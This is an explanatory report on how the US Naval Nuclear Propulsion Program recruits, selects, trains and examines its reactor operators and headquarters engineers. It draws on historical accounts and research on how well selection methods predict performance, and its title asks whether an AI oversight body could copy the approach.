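# How the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program keeps its expertise, and whether an AI oversight body could copy it

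## What is the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program ("the program") is the joint enterprise of the US Navy and the US Department of Energy that designs, builds, operates, maintains and disposes of the reactors in American warships. It includes the ships' crews, the schools that train them, a group of laboratories, six shipyards and many private suppliers. One headquarters organisation, Naval Reactors, controls all of it. The director of Naval Reactors is a four-star admiral who normally serves for eight years. The program's reactors now power every US Navy submarine and aircraft carrier.

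The program trains every nuclear operator who serves on its ships, according to the *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the current director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Since about the mid-1960s it has also recruited nearly all its other experts young and trained them itself. In *Nuclear Navy* (1974), Hewlett and Duncan, historians at the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear energy, hoped to find the "magic formula" of the program's founder, Hyman Rickover, so that others could use it. They noted in their preface that Rickover and his own staff had been unable to define it. Rickover had suggested the book and opened his files for it, but he agreed to check the manuscript only for secrets and factual errors. That makes the book more independent than most of the literature, since the program itself publishes much of what outsiders know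 about the program.

### How the reactor drives the ship

A naval reactor supplies heat to a steam plant (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and heat the water around them. In a pressurised water reactor, the type in all US nuclear ships today, pumps drive that water round a closed, welded loop under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The water passes through steam generators, where its heat crosses a watertight boundary and boils the water in a second closed loop at lower pressure. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make electricity, then condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generators. Because water from the two loops never mixes, the radioactive particles of corroded metal that collect in the first loop stay out of the turbines.

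Nuclear propulsion needs no air, which is why it mattered so much to submarines. A diesel submarine ran its engines on the surface or through a snorkel, and once fully submerged it had a few hours of battery power before it had to come up. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water from the sea, so the main limit on a submerged patrol is the food on board.

This independence puts more responsibility on the crew. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and a submarine under the Arctic ice must find a thin patch and break through it before it can communicate. The program therefore designs its plants for Navy crews to run "without onboard scientists and engineers". Its laboratories answer technical questions from ships at sea, but a crew with a fault at depth may have to act long before an answer could arrive. The crew also cannot simply shut down the reactor and wait, as the staff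 of a power station on land often can, because the ship's propulsion, air, water and heat all depend on it. The sailors also sleep close to the reactor.

Engineers have tried to make naval reactors manageable for their crews. The reactors are small, fairly simple, and stable enough to get through a disturbance without immediate action by an operator. Their fuel elements can withstand the shock of battle and still contain their radioactive products. But a warship's reactor has to change power quickly and often, which a civilian reactor seldom does. Good design gives operators time to think, though they still have to decide what to do, and Rickover held from the beginning that they had to understand why the plant behaved as it did as well as know which steps to follow.

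### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. Rickover was then a captain in the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's ship-design organisation. He had a master's degree in electrical engineering and had run the bureau's electrical section during the war. In 1946 the Navy sent him and several other officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for about a year to learn reactor technology. Physicists already understood how a reactor could make power, but nobody had the materials, components or manufacturing methods to fit one inside a submarine.

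Rickover came back to Washington and lobbied for a naval reactor project until the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch on 4 August 1948 and put him in charge of it. Early in 1949 he took a second post, in the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Reactor Development. By law, the commission controlled reactor development, while the Navy would own and sail the ships. Because Rickover held both jobs, a single staff could work on the reactor and the submarine together, and the Navy and the commission agreed to this arrangement by the end of 1949. The dual post continued after the commission was abolished and Rickover left. The Department of Energy took over the commission's half in the 1970s, and a 1982 executive order, later written into statute, protects the structure.

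He then backed two designs at once. Westinghouse developed the pressurised water reactor at the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, and General Electric worked on a reactor cooled by liquid metal at the Knolls laboratory in New York State. Westinghouse also built a full-scale prototype in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull surrounded by a 300,000-gallon tank of water to simulate the sea. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction on 30 March 1953. In June it ran at full power for 96 hours, long enough to drive a submarine across the Atlantic underwater.

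The program began training operators before it had a working reactor. The first crew of the *Nautilus*, the submarine that would carry the Westinghouse design to sea, reported to Bettis in July 1952, eight months before the prototype first ran. The *Nautilus* put to sea on 17 January 1955, less than seven years after the Navy set up Rickover's branch. The next month it travelled 1,300 miles submerged, from Connecticut to Puerto Rico, in 84 hours. No submarine had previously covered a tenth of that distance underwater.

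The second submarine, the *Seawolf*, sailed in 1957 with the liquid-metal plant. The plant worked, but the Navy found it less attractive for a warship and replaced it with a pressurised water plant after almost two years. Every American nuclear warship since has used pressurised water. Settling on one type of reactor also made training easier, because an operator can apply most of the principles learned on one ship to the next.

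### The parts, and who answers to whom

*Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes a joint program "with central control by a single headquarters organization". Its director, Houston, leads naval nuclear propulsion for the Navy and is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons.

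Naval Reactors is small for what it controls. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the latest budget request, provides for 246 federal staff at headquarters and in the field office that oversees the laboratories, up from an average of 230 in fiscal year 2025. The Navy pays for other staff not included in that figure. By comparison, nearly 8,000 people work at the two main laboratories and roughly 70,000 at the shipyards, not all of whom do nuclear work.

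A small office controls a large enterprise through technical direction, meaning that headquarters engineers themselves decide the major technical questions on design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training. Many government agencies would leave such decisions to a contractor and supervise the contractor's managers. Naval Reactors also stations its own people at the laboratories, shipyards and main suppliers. The head of each field office, called the field representative, reports directly to the director, so news of a problem at a shipyard can reach the director without passing through the shipyard's management.

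The Naval Nuclear Laboratory has four sites, which the government owns and a contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates. Bettis and Knolls do the design and engineering. The Kesselring Site in New York State has a working prototype reactor for testing and training. The Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho receives and examines spent fuel from the ships, so engineers can compare how a core aged with their predictions.

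Another contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the main reactor components from private manufacturers. The heaviest parts take four to eight years to make, and many of the manufacturers have supplied the program for decades. Two private shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build all the ships. Four Navy-owned yards share the work of overhauling, refuelling and retiring them. Naval bases and two tenders, which are floating repair ships, handle smaller jobs in between.

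Operators start in Charleston, South Carolina, with about six months of classes in reactor theory and engineering at Nuclear Power School. They then spend about six months in prototype training, running a working reactor under supervision, either at Kesselring or aboard a moored former submarine in Charleston. After that, they join a ship. Fleet commanders decide where the ship goes and what it does, while Naval Reactors sets the rules for its reactor. The captain answers to both, and no officer may take command of a nuclear ship without completing a course at Naval Reactors headquarters.

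### How large it is now

The Department of Energy counts 96 operating reactor plants, and lists 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers and three platforms for research and training. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, give a larger fleet for the end of 2025: 69 submarines, 12 carriers and three moored training ships. This is most likely because they include ships with running reactors that the Navy has not yet commissioned. The twelfth carrier is almost certainly the *John F. Kennedy*, which was still on its builder's trials in early 2026. With two reactors for each carrier and one for every other vessel, the larger list adds up to the department's 96.

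The usual unit of operating experience is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. The program had passed 7,600 reactor-years by December 2024 and adds nearly a hundred a year at its present size, so the total has probably passed 7,700 since. Its ships had steamed more than 179 million miles by July 2026, according to Williams's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026). Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration and is a former submarine officer who calls Rickover a personal hero, so he is not a neutral source, but his mileage figure agrees with the program's earlier counts. These totals measure how much the program has operated, not how safely.

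Published totals for the program's reactor cores conflict. For the program's 75th anniversary, Naval Reactors (2023) announced that it had operated 273 reactor plants and started up 562 reactor cores of 33 different designs. (A core is the part of a reactor that holds the fuel, and refuelling replaces it.) But the program's handbook, with data to the end of 2024, gives 457 cores, including refuellings. A running total cannot fall, so the two core figures must be counts of different things, and it is safer not to rely on either.

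Between 1952 and December 2024, the program trained or began training just over 158,000 operators, made up of more than 28,000 officers, 127,000 enlisted sailors and 2,300 civilians. The Energy Department's share of the program's cost is $2.13 billion for fiscal year 2026, with $2.39 billion requested for 2027. The Navy pays separately for the ships and for much of their machinery.

### Ships that outlast their crews

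The Navy expects a Virginia-class attack submarine to serve for 33 years, a Columbia-class missile submarine for more than 40 and a Ford-class carrier for 50. Reactor operators stay aboard for a few years at a time. After a first tour at sea, an operator may return to the schools to teach, recruit new sailors, take another post ashore or leave the Navy for industry, where employers are keen to hire them. The carrier *Nimitz* entered service in 1975 and was still in the fleet at the end of 2024, when it was almost certainly older than nearly everyone operating its reactors.

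The program needs a steady supply of new operators to replace those who leave. The total of 158,000 works out at about 2,200 people a year for more than seventy years. More than 13,000 operators trained on the first Idaho prototype and moved on. It ran from 1953 to 1989, the last 22 years on a single core.

The shore side has a slower version of the problem, because some skills go unused for years. Houston told the Senate subcommittee that the program had recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines, the first of that class in nearly 15 years, with cores that had been in storage for decades. The Department of Energy reports a 22-year gap between the Columbia-class propulsion plant and the next submarine plant, the longest in the program's history, and warns that skills such as core design would be hard to rebuild if lost. Part of the money it requests for the next attack submarine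 is meant to keep designers in practice.

The crews, though, face this problem constantly. A reactor's manuals and maintenance records stay with it when the crew changes, but each person who leaves takes away the understanding that Rickover wanted in his operators. Replacements arrive having already qualified, or earned formal permission to operate, on a working reactor ashore, but they must qualify again on the new ship's own plant.

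## How does the program choose its people?

An officer can join the program only if the director of Naval Reactors accepts them after an interview. Rickover began this practice with the first crews, and his successors have kept it. Directors have accepted an average of nearly 400 officers a year since 1952, and have interviewed more than that. Enlisted sailors, who make up most of the operators, get in mainly on test scores.

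The best account of officer selection is Crawford's *Passing Rickover's Muster* (1992), published by the U.S. Naval Institute. John Crawford was a Navy captain who worked at headquarters from 1952 to 1963, and in his last three years there he collected the interviewers' reports and passed them to Rickover. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, by Steven Krahn, a former engineer on the Naval Reactors staff, describes much the same system some decades later. Krahn wrote it to persuade the Department of Energy to manage its own people in a similar way. Both men plainly admired the system, and neither says how many candidates the program turned away.

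### How an officer gets in

The program looks first at grades. In Rickover's time, an officer bound for a ship normally had to stand in the top half of his class at the Naval Academy, the Navy's officer college at Annapolis, or have a comparable record from another college. An engineer bound for headquarters had to be in the top tenth of his engineering or science class. If the candidate was already a submariner, experienced submariners on Rickover's staff first discussed his chances informally with the Bureau of Naval Personnel, which assigns officers to jobs, so some weak candidates probably never reached an interview.

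The published rules now set minimum grades instead of class rank. The U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100A* (2025) covers college students and graduates who want to operate reactors at sea. They need a year of calculus and a year of calculus-based physics, with a C or better in both. For headquarters engineers and school instructors, the U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 100B* (2025) requires a technical degree and a B or better in every technical, mathematics and science course. The director must approve any exception to either set of grade rules. Krahn explains that standards are higher at headquarters because its engineers could not give technical direction unless they were as capable as the contractors' best people.

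A candidate who passes this screen has three separate interviews with senior headquarters staff, both officers and civilians, from different divisions. The interviewers can see the candidate's grades and class standing. They might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem, explain a principle of thermodynamics, or describe something from their degree course. They also ask about hobbies and world affairs, because the program does not want people who are unaware of anything outside their studies. The interviewers have no set questions or formal criteria.

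Crawford read enough of their reports to see what they were looking for. They gave most attention to intelligence, and tried to work out whether good grades came from effort, memory or an ability to reason. Reasoning mattered most because an operator may face an emergency that no procedure fits. They wanted evidence of hard work, such as grades that rose over time or a job that had helped to pay for college. They checked for technical interest by asking how much an officer knew about the equipment he was already responsible for. They also wanted people who meant to stay in the Navy, since training places were scarce and civilian nuclear companies were hiring. Krahn's list is similar but includes "forcefulness" with intelligence and common sense as the qualities that count most, perhaps because a headquarters engineer has to be willing to overrule a contractor.

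Each of the three interviewers then wrote an assessment, and Rickover did not let them compare notes until all had finished, so a senior or persuasive interviewer could not sway the others.

Candidates saw Rickover himself last. John Sheehan, who went through the process as a midshipman (a student at the Naval Academy) in the winter of 1962–63, recalls in *Recollections of Encounters with Admiral Rickover* that he stood at attention throughout. His class rank was just below 100th, and Rickover asked whether he would finish the year above 100th. Many other candidates remembered stranger questions, but Crawford thought Rickover's purposes were fairly consistent. In his view, Rickover wanted complete candour, even about embarrassing things, and disliked answers shaped to please him.

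One young officer, whom the Navy had ordered to attend, told Rickover he would rather study at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and Rickover sent him away. A few days later the officer returned to Washington on his own initiative to say he had changed his mind. Rickover told him it was too late, but accepted him two days later. Crawford believed the officer's independence had won Rickover over.

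Rickover usually followed his staff's advice on candidates. He approved most of those all three interviewers favoured, and when in doubt he often sent the candidate to another senior colleague whose judgement he trusted. He was more forgiving than many of his staff towards people who had succeeded despite difficulties, and he preferred a record that had steadily improved to one that had started well and slipped.

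### What the personnel records missed

The Navy already judged its officers by fitness reports, in which a commanding officer rates a subordinate. Rickover expected candidates from the fleet to have outstanding reports, and for the most important posts his staff went to the Bureau of Naval Personnel to read them. Two of Crawford's cases show why he would not rely on them.

Crawford and two colleagues once approved a young officer stationed at Newport, Rhode Island, largely because he seemed so dedicated to the Navy. In his own interview with the officer, Rickover discovered that he spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds. Rickover immediately called in the interviewers and reprimanded them for missing it. A fitness report covers how an officer does his job and would be unlikely to mention his weekends. The program cared a great deal about whether he would stay after expensive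 training, and his weekends building a second career were better evidence of that than anything he said about his commitment. The case is also evidence against relying on the staff interviews, since three experienced people had asked about commitment and believed the answer.

The other candidate had just commanded an air group, the aircraft and crews that fly from a carrier. The bureau proposed to train him as second-in-command of the *Enterprise*, the first nuclear-powered carrier. His fitness reports were all outstanding, but all three interviewers found him dull and unimaginative. Crawford, who had served as a deck officer on carriers, also found that the candidate had never qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the ship during a watch. Two carriers had recently been in collisions off the Virginia coast. Rickover called the head of the bureau to say that a collision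 involving a nuclear carrier would be intolerable, and the bureau withdrew its nominee.

Crawford was puzzled enough to phone the commanding officer who had written the latest outstanding report. The officer admitted that he had seen little of the man and had not thought highly of what he saw. But he assumed the Navy would never have given the man an air group unless he had earned it, and he did not want to spoil his record. So he had based the rating on the appointment, which was presumably based on earlier ratings. A long run of excellent reports can contain little independent observation if each commander trusts the one before. Reports were still unreliable forty years later. *Effective Predictors of Submarine Junior Officer Technical Competence* (Polk 2003), a master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant, left promotions out of its analysis partly because superiors sometimes wrote good reports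 to help an officer get promoted, regardless of performance.

Crawford, an insider, chose these examples, and in both the interview revealed something that wasn't in the file. He gives no example of a good officer whom the interviews wrongly rejected, but it would have been hard for him to know of one.

### From other services' best to the program's own graduates

Fitness reports mattered only while the program recruited people who already had careers. When Rickover set up his organisation in 1949, he took naval officers and civilians from other technical programs, along with some inherited staff he had no chance to screen. Krahn calls the results mixed, and some of the recruits had to leave. After that Rickover drew on the national laboratories and on engineering duty officers, the Navy's specialists in designing and building ships. He also arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology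 (MIT) to set up a graduate course in nuclear engineering for the officers he chose, and the course helped attract recruits. The first ships' officers were experienced submariners.

By about 1960 these sources were running short, because the Navy was building Polaris ballistic-missile submarines and needed far more nuclear officers than the submarine force could spare. The program began to take top graduates of the Naval Academy as soon as they became officers, then graduates of the Navy's training units at civilian universities, and then graduates of its Officer Candidate School, which trains college graduates to be officers. These new officers did so well that the program stopped recruiting ships' officers from other naval duties.

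The Navy's career rules also made it hard to keep officers at headquarters. The Navy expected engineering duty officers to change jobs every three or four years, and Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear job in that time. He won extensions for his staff, but officers who stayed missed the variety of posts the Navy looked for when promoting people. Some resigned and continued the same work as civilians, and others left. Crawford adds that the number of volunteers from MIT's naval construction course, which had supplied almost all the officer engineers, fell sharply at about this time.

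Headquarters turned to new graduates too, and by the mid-1960s it avoided hiring experienced outsiders. It even chose the mathematics teachers at Nuclear Power School from among recent college graduates. Krahn sums up the policy as "get 'em young and train 'em right", but he adds that an organisation should start growing its own experts only once it has reached a certain technical strength. Naval Reactors had spent its first decade or more borrowing other organisations' best engineers, who could then teach the newcomers.

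This changed selection, because a 22-year-old has no record of performance at work, so the program has to judge how well someone will learn. The program also needs enough good students to want the job. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Education and Professionalism* (1983), the Naval Academy one year compelled some of its graduates to enter nuclear training, with poor results. It later encouraged graduates to enter instead, and in 1983 it filled its nuclear quota for the first time.

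### The enlisted route

Crawford writes that Rickover insisted on interviewing everyone who entered the program, which can only have been true of officers and headquarters staff. Krahn says that Rickover personally approved the enlisted crew of the *Nautilus*, but for the thousands who followed, the program tightened the Navy's ordinary entry standards. Recruits had to be volunteers with a high-school diploma and high scores in mechanical aptitude and intelligence. An older recruiting guide, *Preenlistment Kits*, describes the target group as the top third of a high-school class, plus anyone with a C average or better in a year of algebra. All of them had to take a two-hour qualifying test.

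The main requirement now is a high score on the ASVAB, the aptitude test that all the US armed services give to recruits. The Navy adds up scores in two combinations of four subtests each. An unofficial recruiting page, *Supplementary Test for the Nuclear Field (NF) Program*, puts the standard at about 252 on one combination and 235 on the other. The average score on each subtest is about 50, so a total of 252 means averaging 63 across mathematics, science and related subjects. Applicants who don't qualify on these scores alone may take a further two-hour test. Applicants must also have taken a year of algebra. *Nuke Power Minimum Academic Standards* (2011) reports that the Navy tightened its academic rules that year so that fewer students would fail the training.

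The Navy can adjust cut-offs like these based on results. According to an *ASVAB Validation Technical Report* on another enlisted job, it reviews training performance and recruiting data every year for all its enlisted specialities, and does a full study where many students fall behind or recruiters cannot fill the places. It has good reason to watch nuclear recruits, because they are among the most expensive sailors to recruit and train, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy. The Navy has not published an equivalent annual check for officer selection.

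### The objections

Engineering duty officers had little reason to complain about Rickover's interviews, because a rejection did not harm their careers. But as nuclear boats replaced diesel ones, a submariner he turned down could expect never to command a nuclear submarine. Many in the Navy thought this was too much power for one man, and some resented it more because Rickover had qualified in submarines but never commanded one.

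Rickover's behaviour made it worse. Toti (2010), in *The Wrath of Rickover*, recalls being berated repeatedly and made to spend time in a broom closet when he was a midshipman hoping to join the program. As complaints spread, Rickover had another officer sit in on the interviews, but Crawford explains that the aim was to protect against self-serving stories from candidates he had rejected.

The harshest judgement of the interviews appears in the foreword to an otherwise respectful book, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). Edward Beach, a former captain of the nuclear submarine *Triton*, calls them "legendary for their invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness". He thought that Rickover used them to establish dominance and hardly ever talked about nuclear engineering. Before the interviews, the staff had weeded out the weak candidates, and others had quietly coached the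 rest. Beach wrote that both the candidates Rickover accepted and those he rejected were first-rate.

If Beach was right, the last interview did little to improve the choice, and Crawford's remark that most favoured candidates got through suggests the same. Crawford defends it for other reasons. Because Rickover spent so much time on interviews, his staff could see that he thought people mattered more than anything else in the program. His interviewers also knew that he would check their judgement against his own, as the three who approved the stock-seller found out. Having Rickover decide personally also kept out influence. When the son of a senior Atomic Energy Commission official came for interview, he asked Crawford not to mention his father, and Rickover learned who the father was only after approving the son.

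The practice also survived because Rickover answered to the Atomic Energy Commission for the safety of the prototype reactors. This gave him a strong claim to decide who operated them, and nobody could serve in a ship's reactor plant without first training on a prototype. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy were pleased with his results. Their support explains how he kept his power over selection, but it is weak evidence that the interviews picked the right people.

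### Do interviews like these work?

Researchers measure a selection method by the correlation between candidates' ratings when they apply and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the ratings don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Researchers distinguish structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale, from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask what they like.

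Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) summarizes and updates their 2022 review of research on hiring methods. It puts the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method reviewed, and at 0.19 for unstructured ones. The standard figures since 1998 had been 0.51 and 0.38. Most of the drop came from revising a statistical correction. An employer can observe the performance only of people it hired, and if it hired only high scorers, their scores will be close together and will seem to predict less than they do. Earlier reviewers had made a large adjustment for this in all the studies. Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment was wrong for most of them, because about 80% had tested existing staff whom employers had chosen by other means.

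Oh, Le and Roth replied that bunching can also matter among existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it could, but only if the employer had hired a tenth or fewer of its applicants by a method very similar to the one under test, which they thought was rare. A newer review, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), is no more favorable to interviews. According to a trade-press summary, Recruiting News Network's *Are Job Interviews Failing Us*, the review covered more than 30,000 people and found that interviews explained about 9% of the differences in their performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3.

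The program's system falls between structured and unstructured interviews. It has no fixed questions or scoring, so by the usual definition it is unstructured. But its staff interviews share some strengths of structured ones. Several interviewers judge each candidate independently and write reports, and the technical problems resemble what the candidate will face at school. The interviewers are also senior engineers who know the work well, and Naval Reactors puts interviewing ahead of almost everything else. Sackett and colleagues found wide variation around their averages. Unstructured interviews predicted nothing in about a tenth of settings, while the best tenth reached nearly 0.4, close to the structured average. The three staff interviews may well belong near the top of that range. There is much less reason to think so of Rickover's own interview, which was unpredictable and, if Beach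 is right, seldom technical.

The academic screen has firmer support. Sackett and colleagues lowered their estimate of how well general mental ability predicts performance, but still considered it the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. They noted that nobody had yet redone the training figures with their new method. Navy data also support the screen. In *Selection of Naval Academy graduates for nuclear training*, Killila (2006) analysed the Nuclear Power School grades of 1,096 Academy graduates who attended between 1997 and 2003. Overall class rank and academic average at the Academy predicted those grades best. Graduates with more engineering-based degrees also did better, but grades in technical subjects added little once the overall average was in the model. Graduates with higher marks for military performance did slightly worse.

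Polk followed officers further into their careers, using Academy graduates of 1994 to 1997 who went into submarines. Engineering, mathematics and science graduates did better than humanities graduates in the classroom and on the prototype, but the humanities graduates did as well as the others on the engineer's examination, which officers take after serving on a ship. Polk concluded that they were equally desirable recruits, contrary to Rickover's belief that the best officers had technical backgrounds. His evidence is weaker than Killila's, because Naval Reactors would not release the grades and he could count only passes and failures. Some officers also left before the examination, so the humanities graduates who took it may have been unusually determined.

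Neither study tests the interviews, because everyone studied had already passed them. Krahn claims that the interviews are the main reason fewer officers than enlisted students fail the training, but the officers' college education or the higher academic standards they had met could also explain the difference. Testing the interviews would have required admitting some rejected candidates and seeing how they did, which a director responsible for reactor safety was unlikely to try. The director does learn from cases where an admitted officer fails. The schools cannot drop an officer without the director's personal approval, and Krahn says the rule exists so that the director can find out whether the officer or the system was at fault.

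## How does the program teach and test its operators?

Shore training for operators takes about 12 months for officers and up to 20 for enlisted sailors, according to a recent briefing by Joint Base Charleston, the South Carolina base where most of it happens. The schools there graduate about 2,600 people a year.

Before the program had a school, engineers from the Bettis and Knolls laboratories trained most of the first two submarine crews, while Rickover and his senior engineers tracked their progress. The Navy opened the first Nuclear Power School at New London, Connecticut, in January 1956, with six officers and fourteen enlisted men, according to Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *History*. The school moved several times before settling in Charleston in 1999, but the program has kept the same pattern of six months of theory and six months of practice.

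### An enlisted sailor's route

After boot camp, the program's enlisted recruits go to Nuclear Field "A" School in Charleston, where they learn one of three trades before they learn much about reactors. Machinist's mates look after pumps, turbines and other machinery, electrician's mates look after the electrical equipment, and electronics technicians look after the instruments and controls. Future electricians and electronics technicians spend 17 weeks together on mathematics, electricity, electronics and digital microprocessors, then eight weeks apart on their own equipment. Machinists take 15 weeks in all. *A School*, a web page of Naval Nuclear Power Training Command, which runs both Charleston schools, gives these lengths. The base's briefing gives 12 to 18 weeks, so the Navy may have shortened the courses recently.

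Students have homework every day, and an instructor stays on duty in the evenings to help. Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *Nuclear Field "A" School Student Welcome Package* advises students to do the homework without notes, as if it were an exam, and to mark anything they had to look up. There is one adviser for every 25 students.

Students then attend Nuclear Power School for 24 weeks. They study mathematics, nuclear physics, reactor principles, thermodynamics, the properties of metals, and radiation protection, all at about first-year university level. They spend 40 to 45 hours a week in class and another 10 to 25 studying, according to Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *Nuclear Power School*. That adds up to between 1,200 and 1,700 hours over the course. Krahn quotes a notice on display at the school: "even the smartest have to work as hard as those who struggle to pass."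 Students take frequent exams, and instructors also interview them to check what they know.

She then moves to prototype training in Charleston or New York. Students at Charleston work about 1,500 hours in six months, nearly 60 hours a week, on rotating shifts because the unit trains around the clock. She starts with more lectures and simulators. Then she joins a watch section, the team that runs the plant for one shift, and works alongside experienced operators, according to Navy Personnel Command's *Nuclear Power Training Program* (2007).

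Each post in the plant is a watch station, and an enlisted student must qualify on every station that belongs to her trade. She must take written and oral exams on how the plant and its components work, then operate the station in front of instructors. The instructors also drill her on equipment failures and emergencies, which the Navy calls casualties.

A sailor becomes a trainee again aboard her first ship. Even if she did well at the prototype, she must repeat the exams and practical tests on the ship's own plant before she can stand a watch alone. After that she attends regular lectures, takes part in more casualty drills, and works towards harder stations and eventually supervising others. Many colleges give academic credit for this training, up to 77 credit hours according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. An American bachelor's degree usually takes about 120.

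### An officer's route

Officers skip the trade school because they already have degrees. Their version of Nuclear Power School also lasts 24 weeks, but it goes deeper and adds subjects such as reactor dynamics, the study of how a reactor's power changes over time. The program describes it as a graduate-level course. In prototype training, an officer learns every watch station, including the enlisted ones, and then qualifies as engineering officer of the watch, the person in charge of the propulsion plant during a shift.

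Polk sets out the timetable for a submarine officer who graduated from the Naval Academy in 2003. The officer started Nuclear Power School that June and prototype training in January 2004. He took a basic course for submarine officers from July to October and joined his submarine in November. He had about a year to qualify in submarines, which covers much more than the reactor. An officer bound for a surface ship serves at sea and qualifies as a surface warfare officer before starting nuclear training.

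The program sets time limits on each step. According to Krahn, an officer who falls behind gets a lot of help, but one who still cannot qualify leaves the program permanently.

The next major test is the engineer officer's exam, which qualifies an officer to run a ship's whole engineering department. He can take it once he has qualified in submarines and spent a year in a nuclear job, so the 2003 graduate would have taken it between late 2005 and the spring of 2008. Until now his own ship has examined him, but for this test he travels to Naval Reactors, where headquarters staff give him written and oral exams and the director makes the final decision. A submarine officer must pass before he can head a department. The exam lets headquarters check directly what officers have learned at sea, without relying on their captains' reports.

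An officer chosen to command a nuclear ship returns to headquarters for a three-month course taught by senior Naval Reactors engineers. It covers reactor design and physics, thermodynamics, welding and the properties of metals, chemistry, shielding and radiation control. The exams are harder than the engineer officer's, and the director again decides who passes. Officers who will command a prototype or a moored training ship also take an advanced course at headquarters. The Navy gives command of its aircraft carriers to aviators, who have not risen through jobs in the reactor plant. An aviator about to become a carrier's second-in-command therefore goes in mid-career to Nuclear Power School, where new recruits also train.

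### How many fail

Krahn wrote in the 1990s that roughly one student in ten failed academically. He gives the figure when describing prototype training, so it may not include students who had already failed in the classroom.

The Navy must know the current rate, because Naval Education and Training Command's *Mission, Functions, and Tasks of Naval Nuclear Power Training Command* (2023) requires the schools to keep a database of students who leave for academic and other reasons. But the figures in the base's briefing are too rounded to work out a rate from. Nuclear Power School starts a class of about 400 every eight weeks, or about 2,600 students a year, which is also the number who are supposed to graduate. The Charleston prototype trains about 3,000 a year, more than the schools send it.

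The losses may once have been much heavier. On NukeWorker, an online forum for people in the nuclear industry, an anonymous veteran of a 1990 class recalled that only about half of those who started "A" School finished Nuclear Power School, mostly because of academic failure. By the same account, hardly anyone then failed at the prototype, where the staff complained that they were "a pump and not a filter". This is one person's memory from twenty years later, but it suggests why a single failure rate could mislead, since the rate depends heavily on which stage someone counts from.

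An enlisted sailor who fails usually stays in the Navy. The school arranges a new job for her, and if she volunteered for submarines, she may get priority for another submarine job.

### The engineers at headquarters

The engineers at Naval Reactors never operate a ship's reactor, but they approve the procedures and repairs that operators depend on. Krahn describes how the program trained these engineers in his time.

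New engineers spent part of their first six months on an introductory course in naval nuclear systems. Senior staff taught it, set homework and gave tests. After six to twelve months at headquarters, the engineers went to the Bettis Reactor Engineering School for a full graduate curriculum in nuclear engineering. The curriculum included fluid mechanics, materials science, statistics, instrumentation, and core neutronics, the study of how neutrons behave inside a reactor core.

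The course ended with a project to design a naval reactor. Students received a specification for the core's performance and had to produce the mechanical design, calculate how heat would move through the core, and analyse its safety. The design had to meet the program's ordinary safety rules, including one that required the reactor to shut down safely with one control rod stuck out of the core. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them stops the chain reaction. Adding fuel can make a core last longer, but it also makes the reactor harder to shut down with the remaining rods. A student who had worked through that conflict would be better able to judge a contractor's proposal for a longer-lived core.

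The engineers then had three weeks of shift work at a prototype, to get a feel for a running plant, and two weeks at a shipyard.

At headquarters, senior engineers examined junior ones on the principles behind their assignments and on how their decisions would affect the fleet. The equivalent of qualifying on a watch station was earning signature authority, which is permission to approve proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors. Engineers received it in stages, with higher levels covering more important decisions. Their first tour, which lasted two to five years, was a trial, and the program did not keep people who could not progress.

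An engineer who was to become a field representative first worked in all the important headquarters divisions, then spent one to two years as an assistant in a field office, with more written and oral exams. The field representative there had to endorse the assistant before headquarters would consider him or her to run an office. Naval Reactors also set the selection and training rules for some contractors' staff, such as the physicists who supervise a new core's first chain reaction.

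### Why operators learn the theory

The way a pressurised water reactor responds to steam demand shows the kind of understanding Rickover wanted in his operators. When a ship speeds up, its turbines draw more steam, and the steam generators take more heat out of the reactor's water. The water returns to the core cooler and denser, which makes it better at slowing neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so power rises to meet the demand without anyone touching the control rods. A large steam leak also draws extra steam, so it produces the same falling temperature and rising power. An operator who understands this chain of causes knows to check where the steam is going.

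Krahn explains why a crew that cannot ask for advice needs this understanding. If the plant goes outside its normal limits, the operators have to bring it back and assess any possible damage. In combat, the captain may need to know how far the plant can safely go. The program also made the plants depend more on people. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told a congressional subcommittee that he kept the systems simple and relied mainly on direct control by operators, with as little automation as possible. He considered training at least as important as anything else in the program.

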